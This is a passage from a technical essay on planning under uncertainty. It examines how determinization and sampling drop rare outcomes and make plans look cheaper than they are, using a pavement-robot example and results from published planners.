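| 10 | 5 | 11 | 6 | B | 51 | 45 | 31 |
| 10 | 95 | 11 | 96 | A | 20 | 9 | 0 |
| 100 | both | 101 | 51 | B | 51 | 0 | 31 |
| 100 | 95 | 101 | 96 | B | 51 | −45 | 31 |

Most-likely-outcome determinization keeps A's low-cost outcome, but B's two outcomes are equally likely, so an arbitrary tie-break decides between the second and third rows. If it selects the low-cost outcome, the agent chooses B, which has a predicted cost of 6 but an actual cost of 51.

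In the fourth row, the predicted cost is exactly right but the choice is still wrong. The model predicts B's cost correctly but overestimates A's cost as 101, so the agent never tries A and never discovers the error. An operator who compared predicted and actual costs would find no discrepancy. Dann and colleagues note more generally that two models can agree on the best achievable value and have no near-optimal policy in common.

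What matters for the choice is how the error differs between policies. Lobel and Parr's argument on this, restated for costs, compares the policy that the planner chose with the best one:

$$\text{regret} = (\text{gap of the chosen policy}) - (\text{gap of the best policy}) - (\text{predicted saving}),$$

where the predicted saving is how much cheaper the chosen policy looks in the reduced model. On the pavement this is $100 - 20 - 20 = 60$. If slides were equally likely at both speeds, with probability 0.1, both policies would have a gap of 100. High speed would cost 110 and low speed 130, and the reduced model would lead to the right choice with a very poor forecast.

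### Why all-outcomes determinization never predicts too much

An all-outcomes planner chooses the outcome of each action, so the predicted cost of its lowest-cost plan is never above the optimal cost.

Take an optimal policy $\pi^*$ and start at $s_0$. By the Bellman equation, $V^*(s)$ equals the cost of the action $\pi^*(s)$ plus an average of $V^*$ over the next states. At least one of the next states is no worse than the average. Call it $s'$, so that

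$$C(s,\pi^*(s)) + V^*(s') \le V^*(s).$$

Move to $s'$ and repeat. Costs are positive away from the goal, so $V^*$ falls at every step and no state comes up twice. There are finitely many states, so the path must end at the goal. Adding up the inequalities shows that the actions along it cost at most $V^*(s_0)$ in total. An all-outcomes planner may use this path as a plan, and its cheapest plan costs no more than this one. $\blacksquare$

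The predicted cost is therefore at most the optimal cost, which is at most the actual cost, so the gap is never negative and never smaller than the regret. This holds only if the planner finds the lowest-cost plan, which is not guaranteed with FF. The result also does not extend to single-outcome determinization, as shown in the last row of the table, where the predicted cost is 96 and the optimal cost is 20.

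Heuristic search for an optimal policy needs an initial cost estimate for each state that is never too high. Pineda and Zilberstein get theirs from all-outcomes determinization, and it is never too high for any reduced model in their family because those models contain only outcomes that the full model also has. This guarantee doesn't limit the cost of acting on a plan made with the same determinization. On three simulated racetracks, its policies cost between 103% and 127% more than the optimal ones, while those from the best single-outcome determinization cost between 9% and 49% more.

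### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the plan with the lowest predicted cost adds its own bias. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that someone who picks the option with the best estimate should expect disappointment even if every estimate is right on average, because that option is more likely than the others to have an error in its favour.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a three-line proof, which carries over to costs. Let $c_i$ be the true cost of option $i$ and $\hat c_i$ its estimate. Let $i$ be the option with the lowest estimate and $j$ the one with the lowest true cost. Then

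$$c_i - \hat c_i \;\ge\; c_j - \hat c_i \;\ge\; c_j - \hat c_j.$$

The first step holds because $j$ has the lowest actual cost, and the second because $i$ has the lowest estimate. The estimates do not affect which option is $j$, so the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side, which is the disappointment, therefore averages zero or more.

Smith and Winkler's simplest case has three equally good options whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. The expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations, rising to 1.54 with ten options. Ben-Haim calls this quantity regret, but in the terms used here it is an optimism gap. The regret is zero because all the options are equally good.

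The expected disappointment shrinks when one option is clearly better, though less quickly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaced figures that came from a faulty simulation. When the true values of three options lie one standard deviation apart, the decision maker picks the best one 73% of the time and should still expect a disappointment of 0.54 standard deviations, rather than the 0.22 given in the original paper.

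The curse appears in the choice between A and B even when each estimate is unbiased. Suppose a designer keeps one outcome per action, drawn at random according to the true probabilities. The predicted cost of A is then 11 nine times in ten and 101 otherwise, which averages 20, the correct figure. The predicted cost of B is 6 or 96 with equal probability, which averages 51, also correct. But the planner picks the action with the lower prediction, so its chosen action has an average predicted cost of 12.75 and an average actual cost of 37.05. The average gap of 24.3 comes entirely from selecting the lower prediction.

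Reduced models usually have both problems, because deleting outcomes biases the estimates and the planner then selects among them. The gap between predicted and actual cost averages 60 across all 1,024 pavement policies. The planner picks the policy with the largest gap, 100, because the action with the lowest predicted cost when slides are left out also causes most of the slides.

Having many policies to choose from doesn't necessarily make the curse enormous in planning. Smith and Winkler point out that errors shared between options weaken it, because an error that lowers every estimate equally doesn't affect the ranking. Policies for one problem share most of their states and therefore most of their errors. The pavement's 1,024 policies contain only two distinct errors, one for each speed.

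Dann and colleagues describe the same selection in reinforcement learning, where an agent may train entirely inside a learned simulator. A simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition, and a strong optimiser will find that transition and build its policy around it. The usual training objective rewards average accuracy, which such a flaw barely lowers. Dann and colleagues propose training the simulator against an opponent that searches for the policy with the largest difference between simulated and real value. In their analysis, finding that policy is a reinforcement-learning problem with the simulator's one-step error as the reward. In their experiments, this training reduced prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that mattered for the policy.

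Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation, which pulls extreme estimates towards that expectation. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probability distributions would come from. This is less of a problem when the model is deliberately reduced, since the designer knows the true probabilities.

### Optimism on purpose

Some planners use optimistic models deliberately, to decide what to investigate. *Partially Observable Task and Motion Planning with Uncertainty and Risk Awareness* (Curtis, Matheos et al., 2024) describes TAMPURA, a planner for robots that must search for objects, pick them up or work near people. An engineer lists what each of the robot's skills might achieve, but not the probabilities. Estimating all the probabilities by simulation would take too long, so the planner must decide which are worth estimating.

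One method starts with plans from all-outcomes determinization, simulates steps from them, and raises the cost of relying on outcomes that seldom occur. Each outcome's cost is based on $-\log p$, where $p$ is a deliberately generous estimate of its probability. Adding these costs along a plan corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the lowest-cost plan is the one most likely to go exactly as written. An outcome that the planner has never simulated keeps its low cost, so the planner favors plans that use it. If the outcome then fails to occur in twenty out of twenty simulations, its estimate in the tenth round of learning falls from 0.9 to about 0.1, and the planner turns to other plans.

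When a plan is too optimistic, TAMPURA loses only simulation time, and it uses the failure to correct its model. FF-Replan discovers its errors during execution and keeps the same model afterwards. TAMPURA also drops the determinization before it acts, so the robot chooses its actions using a model that includes all the outcomes the simulations revealed, with their estimated probabilities.

Curtis and colleagues tested how much the method of choosing actions matters by changing only that method and keeping the optimistic learning. They scored each method by its average discounted reward over 20 trials per task. In a search for a hidden object, planning with probabilities scored 0.63, compared with 0.27 for a determinization that assumes the most likely observation and 0.32 for one that weights all outcomes. When the robot had to stack objects whose positions it knew only roughly, the scores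 were 0.66, 0.65 and 0.70, which is no real difference given standard errors of about 0.07. The robot could recover from most failures in the stacking task, much as in the block-stacking puzzles on which FF-Replan did well.

Tarbouriech and colleagues use optimism similarly when an agent has to estimate an SSP's probabilities from samples. Solving the estimated problem directly can fail, because the estimates may leave no policy that reaches the goal. Their algorithm instead plans with the most favourable probabilities that are compatible with the data. With high probability, the resulting cost estimate is no higher than the optimal cost, as in all-outcomes determinization. But here the algorithm keeps collecting samples, which narrow the range of compatible probabilities, until it can guarantee that the policy's true cost is close to optimal.

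## Why the ignored outcomes can be the costly ones

There is an argument that designers should expect a reduced model's forecast to be too low:

1. Designers drop outcomes for their low probability, which gives no information about their cost.
2. Small chances add up over many actions, so a run may well include some of the dropped outcomes.
3. Some of those outcomes are dead ends, so their cost has no limit.
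4. Replanning, the standard defence, fails in dead ends and in states that are unsafe for replanning.

Each premise has an answer, and how much of the argument survives depends on the problem.

### Low probability and high cost

Most-likely-outcome determinization depends only on probabilities, so it removes the pavement robot's slide from the model whether recovery costs 1 or 10,000. Suppose a designer can keep only one of two outcomes on the leaf-covered segment, the slide or the spinning wheels. A designer who keeps the more likely one will drop the slide, even though it accounts for 10 of the 10.3 that each attempt adds to the gap.

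Using probability to decide which outcomes to ignore is practical because the problem description already gives the probabilities. An outcome's extra cost, however, depends on what the agent can do afterwards, and working that out is much of the calculation the designer hoped to avoid.

A planner may also have good reason to drop improbable outcomes, however bad they are. *Plan Development using Local Probabilistic Models* (2013) describes CIRCA, a planner that has to fit its reactions into a limited schedule and guarantee that its plans avoid failure. If it had to guarantee a reaction even to "flight into a tornado", it might find no plan. CIRCA therefore removes states whose probability is below a low threshold. It then looks for plans in which every state above a second, much higher threshold can reach the goal.

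The user sets CIRCA's initial lower threshold on probability, and the system raises it when the schedule cannot hold all the reactions. What the planner ignores therefore depends partly on how full the schedule is. Limited room is a good reason to drop something, but a weaker reason to choose what to drop by probability alone. If a tornado and a bumpy landing had the same probability, the planner would drop both at the same threshold, even though the tornado would do far more damage.

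### Small chances over a long run

If each action has a probability $p$ of a dropped outcome, the outcome occurs at least once in $n$ actions with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. Over the ten pavement segments, the chance of at least one slide is 65% at high speed and 18% at low speed. That chance passes 50% after 7 segments at high speed, while at low speed it would take a longer pavement of 35 segments. Limiting the probability of each dropped outcome therefore does not limit how often something unplanned happens in a run.

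Small chances also add up when different rare events lead to the same state. A hundred removed states with a probability of 0.001 each could all lead to one later state and give it a probability of 0.1. CIRCA's thresholds work as intended only if this accumulation never raises a state's probability above either threshold, and *Plan Development using Local Probabilistic Models* acknowledges that this is virtually impossible to guarantee.

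A planner can instead limit the probability of reaching a state without a plan at any point in the run. RFF, which won the 2008 probabilistic planning competition, starts with a plan from a determinization and adds plans for states outside it. It stops when this probability is below a threshold. Pineda and Zilberstein used a threshold of 0.2 in their tests. With that value, RFF would have to add plans for eight of the ten street states to a high-speed plan for the pavement, because the chance of a slide on the two remaining segments is $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$.

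This avoids most of the replanning, but it does not prevent the slides. Every added plan also comes from a determinization, and if that determinization leaves out slides, the lowest-cost plan is still to drive fast. The robot would usually have a plan ready when it ended up in the street, but it would end up there just as often, and its expected cost would still be 110.

Frequent exceptions are not necessarily costly. If recovery cost 1, the robot could slide in most crossings and high speed would still be the best choice. Small chances that add up are a serious problem only when the outcomes themselves are costly.

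### Dead ends

On the original pavement, the worst possible outcome is ten slides at 100 each, for a total cost of 1,000. Suppose that in one slide out of a hundred, a car destroys the robot. The robot is then destroyed in about 1.0% of crossings at high speed and 0.2% at low speed. If destruction has infinite cost, the optimism gap is infinite for all 1,024 policies, even though destruction is five times as likely at high speed.

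The infinite cost is arguably an artefact of the definition, since a robot has a price and, if nobody is hurt, its owner loses no more than that. But even with a finite loss of 50,000, accidents add about 500 to the expected cost at high speed, which is fifty times the predicted cost, and about 100 at low speed. The size of such a loss depends on the value of what the agent can destroy, which may be unrelated to the costs of its ordinary actions.

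Pineda and Zilberstein point out that a planner using only the most likely outcomes may never consider the ones that lead to dead ends. All-outcomes determinization keeps every outcome, but it can still hide dead ends.

*Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains* (2024) shows that using the all-outcomes model to identify dead ends is only partly safe. It covers problems in which actions have several possible outcomes without stated probabilities. A dead end is a state from which the problem has no solution. Because a solution must work whichever outcomes occur, a state can be a dead end even if the goal is reachable from it. Every dead end in the all-outcomes model is also a dead end in the original problem, but some dead ends in the original problem are not dead ends in the model.

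Suppose the robot's only way home is an icy bridge, which it either crosses or slides off into a river. No policy can guarantee that it gets home. But the all-outcomes planner treats "cross the bridge successfully" as a separate action that the robot can choose, so it finds a plan that gets the robot home.

A reduced model can have dead ends that the full model does not, if the designer drops every outcome that makes progress. Pineda and Zilberstein check for this on small problems by adding an artificial start state that leads to every other state and linking the goals back to it. Any state with a path to a goal can then reach every other state, so if some state cannot, the reduced model contains a dead end.

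False dead ends are often easier to notice than hidden ones. If false dead ends cut off every route, as in Zeno Travel, the planner reports that no plan exists. If the model hides a real dead end, the planner returns a plan that looks normal.

### Where replanning fails

*Probabilistic Temporal Planning*, a tutorial by Mausam, Smith and Thiébaux, lists four problems with replanning: processing power, safety, lost opportunities and dead ends. If a car has destroyed the pavement robot, replanning can't help, and the decision that mattered was the robot's earlier choice of speed.

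An agent that ignores a possible outcome can miss an opportunity even when it faces no danger. *POrTAL* (2025), which itself builds on determinization, gives the example of a robot looking for a cup that may be on a desk or on a kitchen table. The robot passes the table on its way to the desk. FF-Replan does not consider both possibilities, so it generally sends the robot to the desk first and back to the kitchen if the cup is not there. Checking the table on the way would have avoided the return trip, but the robot replans only after it has passed the table.

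Safety is the concern of Saisubramanian and Zilberstein. In their approach a human specifies the states in which it is risky for the agent to stop and compute. Let $D(s')$ be true for those states, and let $P(s,a)$ be the set of outcomes that the reduced model $M'$ keeps. They define

$$\mathrm{NSE}(M') = \{\,s' \mid T(s,a,s')>0,\ D(s')=\text{true},\ s'\notin P(s,a)\,\}.$$

A state belongs to this set if the full model includes it as an outcome of some action, the reduced model omits it for that action, and the human considers it unsafe for replanning. NSE stands for negative side effects, a term Saisubramanian and Zilberstein adopt from 2016 work on AI safety by Amodei and colleagues. Here it means undesired behaviour caused by ignoring outcomes in planning.

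If the human marks all ten street states, the model without slides has ten negative side effects and the full model has none. With the full model, the robot can still end up in the street, since it slides in 18% of crossings even at low speed, but it has its next action ready when it gets there. The definition of a negative side effect covers the danger of stopping to plan in the street but not the danger of being there, which has to be included in the costs.

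Saisubramanian and Zilberstein classify negative side effects by four properties, and they place replanning in an unsafe state as follows:

| Property | Possible values | Replanning in an unsafe state |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | reversible or irreversible | irreversible |
| Severity | significant or insignificant | depends on the state |
| Occurrence | avoidable or unavoidable | avoidable |
| Observability | fully or partially observable | fully observable |

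Pausing in the street to replan is avoidable because a robot with the full model never has to replan, and observable because the robot can tell that it is in the street. "Irreversible" is the least obvious of these labels, since a robot that pauses in an empty street and then drives on has done no lasting harm.

This approach depends heavily on which states the human marks. For a simulated electric car that buys and sells electricity while parked, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein used the time left before departure, whether it was a peak hour, and whether the battery held enough charge. For a simulated racing car, the features included hitting a wall or a pothole, and also moving away from the goal, which is inefficient but not obviously dangerous. The marked states can therefore include some that are merely undesirable.

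A faster computer weakens the objection about unsafe states. If the robot needs only a millisecond to find a new plan, stopping in the street to compute it adds almost no danger. Pineda and Zilberstein's method also shortens the pause, by computing the next plan during the current action. But neither a faster computer nor this method helps the robot in a dead end or corrects its original choice of speed.

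The alternatives to replanning have drawbacks too. Mausam and colleagues describe conservative plans as wasteful and plans with a branch for each contingency as very difficult to make. A designer therefore needs a way to tell when replanning is good enough.

### Little and Thiébaux's criterion

Little and Thiébaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, addressed this question and called the problems on which a replanner should do badly "probabilistically interesting". *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), a blog post that summarises their work informally, gives three conditions:

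- More than one path leads from the start to the goal.
- Where two paths diverge, the agent has a choice of actions that changes the probability of taking one path or the other.
- There is a dead end that the agent can avoid in a non-trivial way. This means that at some state on a path to the goal, one action leads to the dead end with a higher probability than another, and both actions leave some chance of reaching the goal.

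With a single path, any planner that finds it does equally well. If luck alone decides between the paths, a better planner cannot improve the result. The requirement that both actions might reach the goal excludes dead ends that are easy to avoid. A replanner avoids these without considering probabilities, because it has no reason to choose an action that can never lead to the goal. The ordinary block-stacking problem does not meet the criterion because the worst that can happen is that a block falls, which is not a dead end.

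Little and Thiébaux's "climber" problem meets all three conditions with very few states. Someone is stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. Calling for help is certain to bring the ladder back, while climbing down without it ends in a fatal fall with probability 0.4. A planner that keeps only each action's most likely outcome deletes the fall and chooses the climb, which takes fewer steps. An all-outcomes planner that looks for the shortest plan also chooses the climb, because it can select the outcome in which the climb succeeds.

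A third method keeps the all-outcomes actions but, like TAMPURA, bases the cost of each outcome on $-\log p$, where $p$ is its probability. Calling for help and using the ladder then has zero cost, while a successful climb has a cost of $-\log 0.6$, or about 0.51, so this planner calls for help. *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* notes that the method does less well on many other problems.

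The ignored outcomes can be costly because the method compares only single courses of events. Suppose that one action reaches the goal with probability 0.6 and a dead end otherwise. Another action leads to one of two rooms with equal probability, and from either room the agent is certain to reach the goal. The most likely single route to the goal has probability 0.6 with the first action and 0.5 with the second, so the planner chooses the first. It then fails 40% of the time, although the second action would always have succeeded.

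The criterion concerns the chance of reaching the goal, so it does not warn of accidents that are costly but survivable. The original pavement, for example, has no dead ends and does not meet the criterion, yet the robot that plans without slides incurs more than twice the optimal cost. If a car can destroy the robot, the problem meets all three conditions.

A problem can also meet the criterion for being probabilistically interesting even though a replanner can handle it well. Pineda and Zilberstein found one such problem in which planning with the right determinization produces the optimal policy.

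### Planning as if every tyre will go flat

The problem is triangle tireworld, from Little and Thiébaux. As in the 2004 competition's Tireworld, every move may cause a flat tyre, which strands a car without a spare. The roads form a triangle with the goal at one corner, and only one path to the goal has a spare at every location.

A single-outcome determinization of this problem either leaves out flat tyres or makes every move cause one. Without flats, spares are irrelevant and the planner takes the shortest route. With a flat on every move, the car can continue only from locations with spares, so the planner has to take the one path that has them throughout. For triangles of any size, this path is also optimal in the full problem, because a flat tyre can never strand the car on it.

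Pineda and Zilberstein tested both determinizations on ten problems, with at most 50 trials and 20 minutes for each. The table shows in how many trials the car reached the goal.

| Assumption in the reduced model | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problems 4 to 9 | Problem 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every move causes a flat tyre | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 each | 28 |
| No move causes a flat tyre | 30 | 10 | 4 | 0 each | 0 |

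In total, the planner succeeded in 478 of 500 trials with the pessimistic model and 44 with the optimistic one. The pessimistic model's 22 failures were all on the last problem, where the planner ran out of time. The two models are equally simple, with one outcome per action, so the difference comes entirely from which outcome the designer kept.

In a second experiment, Pineda and Zilberstein used the version of this problem from the 2008 competition, where the probability of a flat tyre is exactly one half. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the most-likely-outcome rule does not determine which to keep. Their version of FF-Replan with this rule reached the goal in every trial, evidently because it broke the tie in favour of the flat tyre. They note that the other choice would have given a much worse result. The all-outcomes version did not have to break a tie, but its success rate fell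 quickly as the problems grew.

This is strong evidence that leaving out a dead end can ruin a plan, but weaker evidence about how often that happens, because Little and Thiébaux devised the problem while explaining when replanners fail.

### Why not always keep the worst outcome?

Pineda and Zilberstein reject a general rule of always keeping the worst outcome, though the results for triangle tireworld might suggest one. They say the rule would perform poorly on simulated racetracks but give no figures for that.

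In the pavement example, if the model keeps only the slide, every segment costs $1 + 100 = 101$ at high speed and $3 + 100 = 103$ at low speed. The planner therefore chooses high speed, as it did when the model had no slides. The predicted cost is now 1,010 instead of 10, but the actual cost is still 110. A model that assumes the worst, like one that assumes the best, leaves out the fact that a slide is five times as likely at high speed.

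The rule can also make an agent too cautious. Suppose there is a covered walkway where the robot cannot slide but each segment costs 60. The worst-outcome planner compares 60 with 101 and takes the walkway, at a total cost of 600, although driving slowly on the pavement would cost 50 on average. The rule succeeds in triangle tireworld because the best route in the full problem is also one on which the worst outcome does no harm.

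In Zenotravel, the 2008 competition's version of Zeno Travel, the best determinization leaves out failures. Five kinds of action succeed with probabilities of only 1/2, 1/4, 1/7, 1/15 and 1/25, but the agent can try again after each failure.

Pineda and Zilberstein's planner, which assumed success in all five cases, and the all-outcomes version of FF-Replan both solved every round of all ten problems. The most-likely-outcome version of FF-Replan failed in almost every round because, as in Zeno Travel, its model contained no route to the goal. Assuming success still produces very poor forecasts. If an action succeeds once in 25 attempts, the model predicts one attempt, but the agent needs 25 on average. The agent has to finish the action anyway, so this error need not lead to a bad choice.

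### Choosing a determinization by trial

Since no fixed rule works everywhere, Pineda and Zilberstein propose to find out by experiment. Their algorithm, LEARNING-DET, tries every single-outcome determinization on a small problem and uses the best one on larger problems of the same kind. It works as follows:

1. List all the determinizations, with one outcome for each type of action. A domain with five types of chance action and two outcomes for each has $2^5 = 32$.
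2. For each determinization, simulate an agent that plans with it and replans when necessary. The simulation uses the full model, so the dropped outcomes do occur.
3. Estimate how often the agent reaches the goal, and at what average cost.
4. Keep the determinizations with the highest success rate, and choose the one among them with the lowest cost.

Many of the candidates make the goal unreachable, so the algorithm caps the cost of any state during planning. It assumes the same outcome for an action type throughout the domain. In triangle tireworld, for instance, it cannot assume a flat tyre on one road and none on another.

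The pavement has two types of chance action, driving at high speed and driving at low speed, so there are four determinizations. Suppose the planner finds the lowest-cost plan in each.

| Outcome kept at high speed | Outcome kept at low speed | Speed chosen | Predicted cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| next segment | next segment | high | 10 | 110 |
| next segment | slide | high | 10 | 110 |
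| slide | next segment | low | 30 | 50 |
| slide | slide | high | 1,010 | 110 |

All four reach the goal every time, so LEARNING-DET would choose the third row for its lower cost. That model wrongly assumes that the robot always slides at high speed and never slides at low speed. But these two errors still lead it to rank the slower speed above the faster one, which is correct. A trial on a single segment, with actual costs of 11, 11, 5 and 11, would have been enough to find this combination of outcomes. Neither the most-likely-outcome rule nor the worst-outcome rule would have selected it.

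Pineda and Zilberstein ran LEARNING-DET on the first problem of four domains from the 2008 competition. The algorithm chose the following outcomes, with their true probabilities in brackets:

| Domain | Outcomes that the chosen model keeps |
|---|---|
| Triangle tireworld | A move always causes a flat tyre (0.5) |
| Exploding blocks | A block detonates when the agent puts it on the table (0.4), but not when the agent puts it on another block (0.9) |
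| Ordinary blocks | Picking up a block fails (0.25) and putting a tower on a block fails (0.9); the other three actions succeed (0.75, 0.75 and 0.1) |
| Zenotravel | All five actions succeed (0.5, 0.25, 1/25, 1/15 and 1/7) |

The choice of which outcomes to keep is pessimistic for the tyres, optimistic for the aircraft and mixed for both kinds of blocks. Some of the kept outcomes are likely and others are not. The choice hardly mattered with ordinary blocks, since every planner in the comparison solved every round. The search and the solution of the first problem took about two minutes in total in the slowest case.

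Exploding blocks are a harder test because a single detonation can destroy whatever is under the block and may make the goal unreachable. Pineda and Zilberstein used a planner called FF-LAO\*, which plans with the full probabilities until it reaches its limit of exceptions and then calls FF on the chosen determinization. They ran each planner on ten problems, with 50 rounds per problem.

| Planner | Rounds solved out of 500 |
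|---|---|
| FF-LAO\* with the learned model, three exceptions | 252 |
| Short-sighted planning | 250 |
| FF-LAO\* with the learned model, one exception | 214 |
| FF-Replan, all outcomes | 200 |
| FF-Replan, most likely outcomes | 187 |
| RFF | 187 |

The difference between 252 and 250 is too small to matter, but the learned model did worse than the simple most-likely-outcome rule when it allowed no exceptions. It solved rounds in only three of the ten problems, for a total of at most 150, compared with 187 for the simple rule. LEARNING-DET had tried every alternative on the first problem, but the one that worked best there did not work best on the larger problems.

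One likely reason is that the harm from a detonation depends on what is under the block and whether the agent still needs it. A model that assumes the same result for every block placed on the table cannot represent this. Allowing exceptions helps because it lets the planner weigh the chance of a detonation in each situation. Even so, the best planner failed in almost half the rounds, and we cannot tell how many of those failures were avoidable without knowing the optimal success rate.

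### When an omission is dangerous

An outcome's probability is a poor guide to whether a designer can safely leave it out. In Zenotravel, the planner could ignore a failure with a probability of 0.96 because the agent could try again. In triangle tireworld, ignoring flat tyres led to complete failure on most problems. On the pavement, ignoring a slide with a probability of 0.1 more than doubled the cost.

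Leaving an outcome out of the model can lead the agent to a bad choice, but only if the outcome is hard or impossible to repair and the agent could have made it less likely by acting differently beforehand. If all the available actions carry the same risk of the same accident, leaving it out makes the forecast less accurate but doesn't change how the actions rank. If the accident is easy to repair, the agent can replan after it happens.

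Another reason to keep an outcome in the model is that it may lead to a state where replanning is unsafe. The robot needs to have its next action planned before it ends up in the street, even if every available action is equally likely to put it there and getting out is easy.

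## Planners that lose rare outcomes by sampling or by learning

A planner can lose an outcome even when no designer removes it. Many planners simulate a limited number of possible futures instead of listing every outcome of an action, then choose the plan that does best in those futures. Others use a model that a neural network learned from recorded experience. In both cases a rare outcome can be missing, and the plan then looks better than it is, as with a reduced model.

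### When a sample misses an outcome

If an outcome has probability $p$, a sample of $N$ independent futures misses it with probability $(1-p)^N$. In the version of the pavement problem where a car destroys the robot in one slide out of a hundred, the chance of destruction on a single segment at high speed is $0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.001$. A planner that simulates the segment 500 times misses this outcome with probability $0.999^{500}$, or about 61%. If it does, it plans as if no car could hit the robot.

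In the other 39% of samples, the planner overestimates the risk, because even one destruction in 500 futures makes the accident look twice as likely as it is. The estimated probability is right on average over many samples, but the planner acts on only one.

A planner must sample 2,995 futures to have a 95% chance of seeing the accident at least once, and many more to get a usable estimate of its probability. According to *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2015), the typical error, as a fraction of the true probability, is about $1/\sqrt{Np}$. Reducing this error to 10% would take about 100,000 futures for this one segment.

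Planners use small samples to save computation. *DESPOT* (2016) describes a planner for partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), problems in which the agent cannot observe its state exactly. The planner searches over a fixed set of $K$ scenarios, each a sequence of random numbers that determines how chance events turn out for any actions the agent might take. *Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2020) compares search trees for a problem with 3 actions, 18 possible observations and 5 steps. The full tree has on the order of $(3 \times 18)^5$ nodes, or 459 million, while a tree built from 500 scenarios has on the order of $3^5 \times 500 = 121{,}500$.

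DESPOT draws new scenarios before every action, so it may sample an outcome at the next step that it missed at this one, whereas a determinization omits the same outcomes every time. But a better sample doesn't help if the agent has already taken the dangerous action.

### Why the best plan in a sample looks too cheap

Choosing the plan that does best in a sample makes the forecast too low on average, even though the sample is a fair one. Let $c(x)$ be the expected cost of plan $x$, $\hat c_N(x)$ its average cost in $N$ sampled futures, and $x^*$ the plan with the lowest expected cost. The planner predicts the smallest $\hat c_N(x)$ it can find, which is never above $\hat c_N(x^*)$. Averaging over all possible samples gives

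$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_x \hat c_N(x)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\hat c_N(x^*)\big] = c(x^*).$$

This short proof is from Kleywegt and Shapiro's *The Sample Average Approximation Method for Stochastic Discrete Optimization*. The result is closely related to the optimizer's curse but stronger, because the predicted cost is on average no higher than the cost of the best plan, which is itself no higher than the cost of the chosen plan. The average optimism gap is therefore at least as large as the average regret. The prediction from all-outcomes determinization never exceeds the best plan's cost, but a prediction from sampling can if the sample happens to contain too many accidents.

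The effect is easy to calculate for a single pavement segment, with a recovery cost of 100 and no cars. Suppose the planner samples ten futures. Each contains one random number between 0 and 1, and the robot slides at high speed if the number is below 0.1 and at low speed if it is below 0.02. High speed looks cheaper whenever none of the ten numbers falls between 0.02 and 0.1, which has probability $0.92^{10} = 0.434$. Otherwise low speed looks cheaper. Slides that happen at either speed add 2 to the predicted cost on average, so the averages are:

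- predicted cost: $2 + 0.434 \times 1 + 0.566 \times 3 \approx 4.1$;
- optimal cost: 5;
- actual cost: $0.434 \times 11 + 0.566 \times 5 \approx 7.6$.

With 100 futures the average prediction is 4.997, and the planner chooses the wrong speed in at most about 1% of samples. Kleywegt and Shapiro note that the bias always shrinks as the sample grows and tends to be larger when many plans are nearly as good as the best one.

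But no sample size is large enough for every problem. Kleywegt and Shapiro show this with a choice between three options where one parameter sets how rare an event is. With the parameter at 999, the event has probability 0.001 and the costs are (a negative cost is a gain):

| Option | Cost without the event | Cost with the event | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 1,998 | 0.999 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
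| C | 2 | −999 | 0.999 |

Option B is best, but a planner that samples 500 futures never chooses it. In 61% of these 500-future samples, the event is missing and A looks like a certain gain. In the rest, the event occurs at least once. Even one occurrence makes C look profitable, because its average cost is then $(499 \times 2 - 999)/500 = -0.002$.

### Hindsight optimization

Yoon, Fern and Givan, who wrote the 2007 account of FF-Replan, later worked on a planner that takes probabilities into account. It needs more computation, because it solves many problems without chance before each action, while FF-Replan solves one and replans only after a surprise. Yoon, Fern and colleagues (2008), in *Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight*, report that it outperforms FF-Replan on many problems. The method, hindsight optimization, works as follows:

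1. For each action available now, sample a number of futures. Each future specifies in advance how the chance events will turn out.
2. Solve each future as a problem without chance, starting with that action.
3. Average the resulting costs, and take the action with the lowest average.
4. Observe the new state and start again.

Unlike an all-outcomes planner, a hindsight planner has to accept the sampled outcomes, so accidents occur in its futures about as often as they should. But it solves each future knowing everything that will happen, while the real agent has to act without that knowledge.

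This adds a source of optimism that larger samples do not remove. Write $c(\pi,\omega)$ for the cost of policy $\pi$ in future $\omega$. In every single future, the best plan for that future costs no more than any policy the agent could follow, so

$$\mathbb{E}_\omega\big[\min_{x} c(x,\omega)\big] \;\le\; \min_\pi \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[c(\pi,\omega)\big].$$

The left-hand side is the cost for someone who knows the future, and the right-hand side is the optimal cost for someone who does not. The difference between the two remains as $N$ grows, whereas the bias of a sampled average disappears.

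On the original pavement, a planner that knows each random number drives fast when no slide is coming, at a cost of 1. It slows down when only high speed would cause a slide, at a cost of 3, and drives fast when a slide is unavoidable, at a cost of 101. Its average cost per segment is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.08 \times 3 + 0.02 \times 101 = 3.16$, compared with an optimal cost of 5.

The robot may still make the right choice. With a large sample, the method compares 11 for a fast first segment with 5 for a slow one, and adds the same $9 \times 3.16$ to each for the remaining segments. It therefore chooses low speed there and on every later segment. The predicted cost is about 33.4 and the actual cost is 50, so the prediction is 16.6 too low, but regret is zero.

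The planner chooses badly when one action leads to a place where foreknowledge would be especially useful. Suppose the robot can take a covered walkway at a cost of 20, or drive to a pair of ramps at a cost of 1. Each ramp costs 1 to cross. One ramp, equally likely to be either, will send the robot into the street, where recovery costs 100. The robot cannot tell which ramp is safe. Each sampled future specifies the safe ramp, so the planner predicts a cost of 2 and sends the robot to the ramps, however many futures it samples. Once there, the robot has to guess, so the expected total cost is $1 + 1 + 50 = 52$.

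### Drawing rare events more often

Importance sampling deals with missing outcomes without a larger sample. The planner draws rare, costly events more often than they really occur, then gives them less weight when it calculates the average. If $p(s)$ is the true probability of a sampled event $s$ and $q(s)$ the probability with which the planner draws it, the estimate of the expected cost $f$ is

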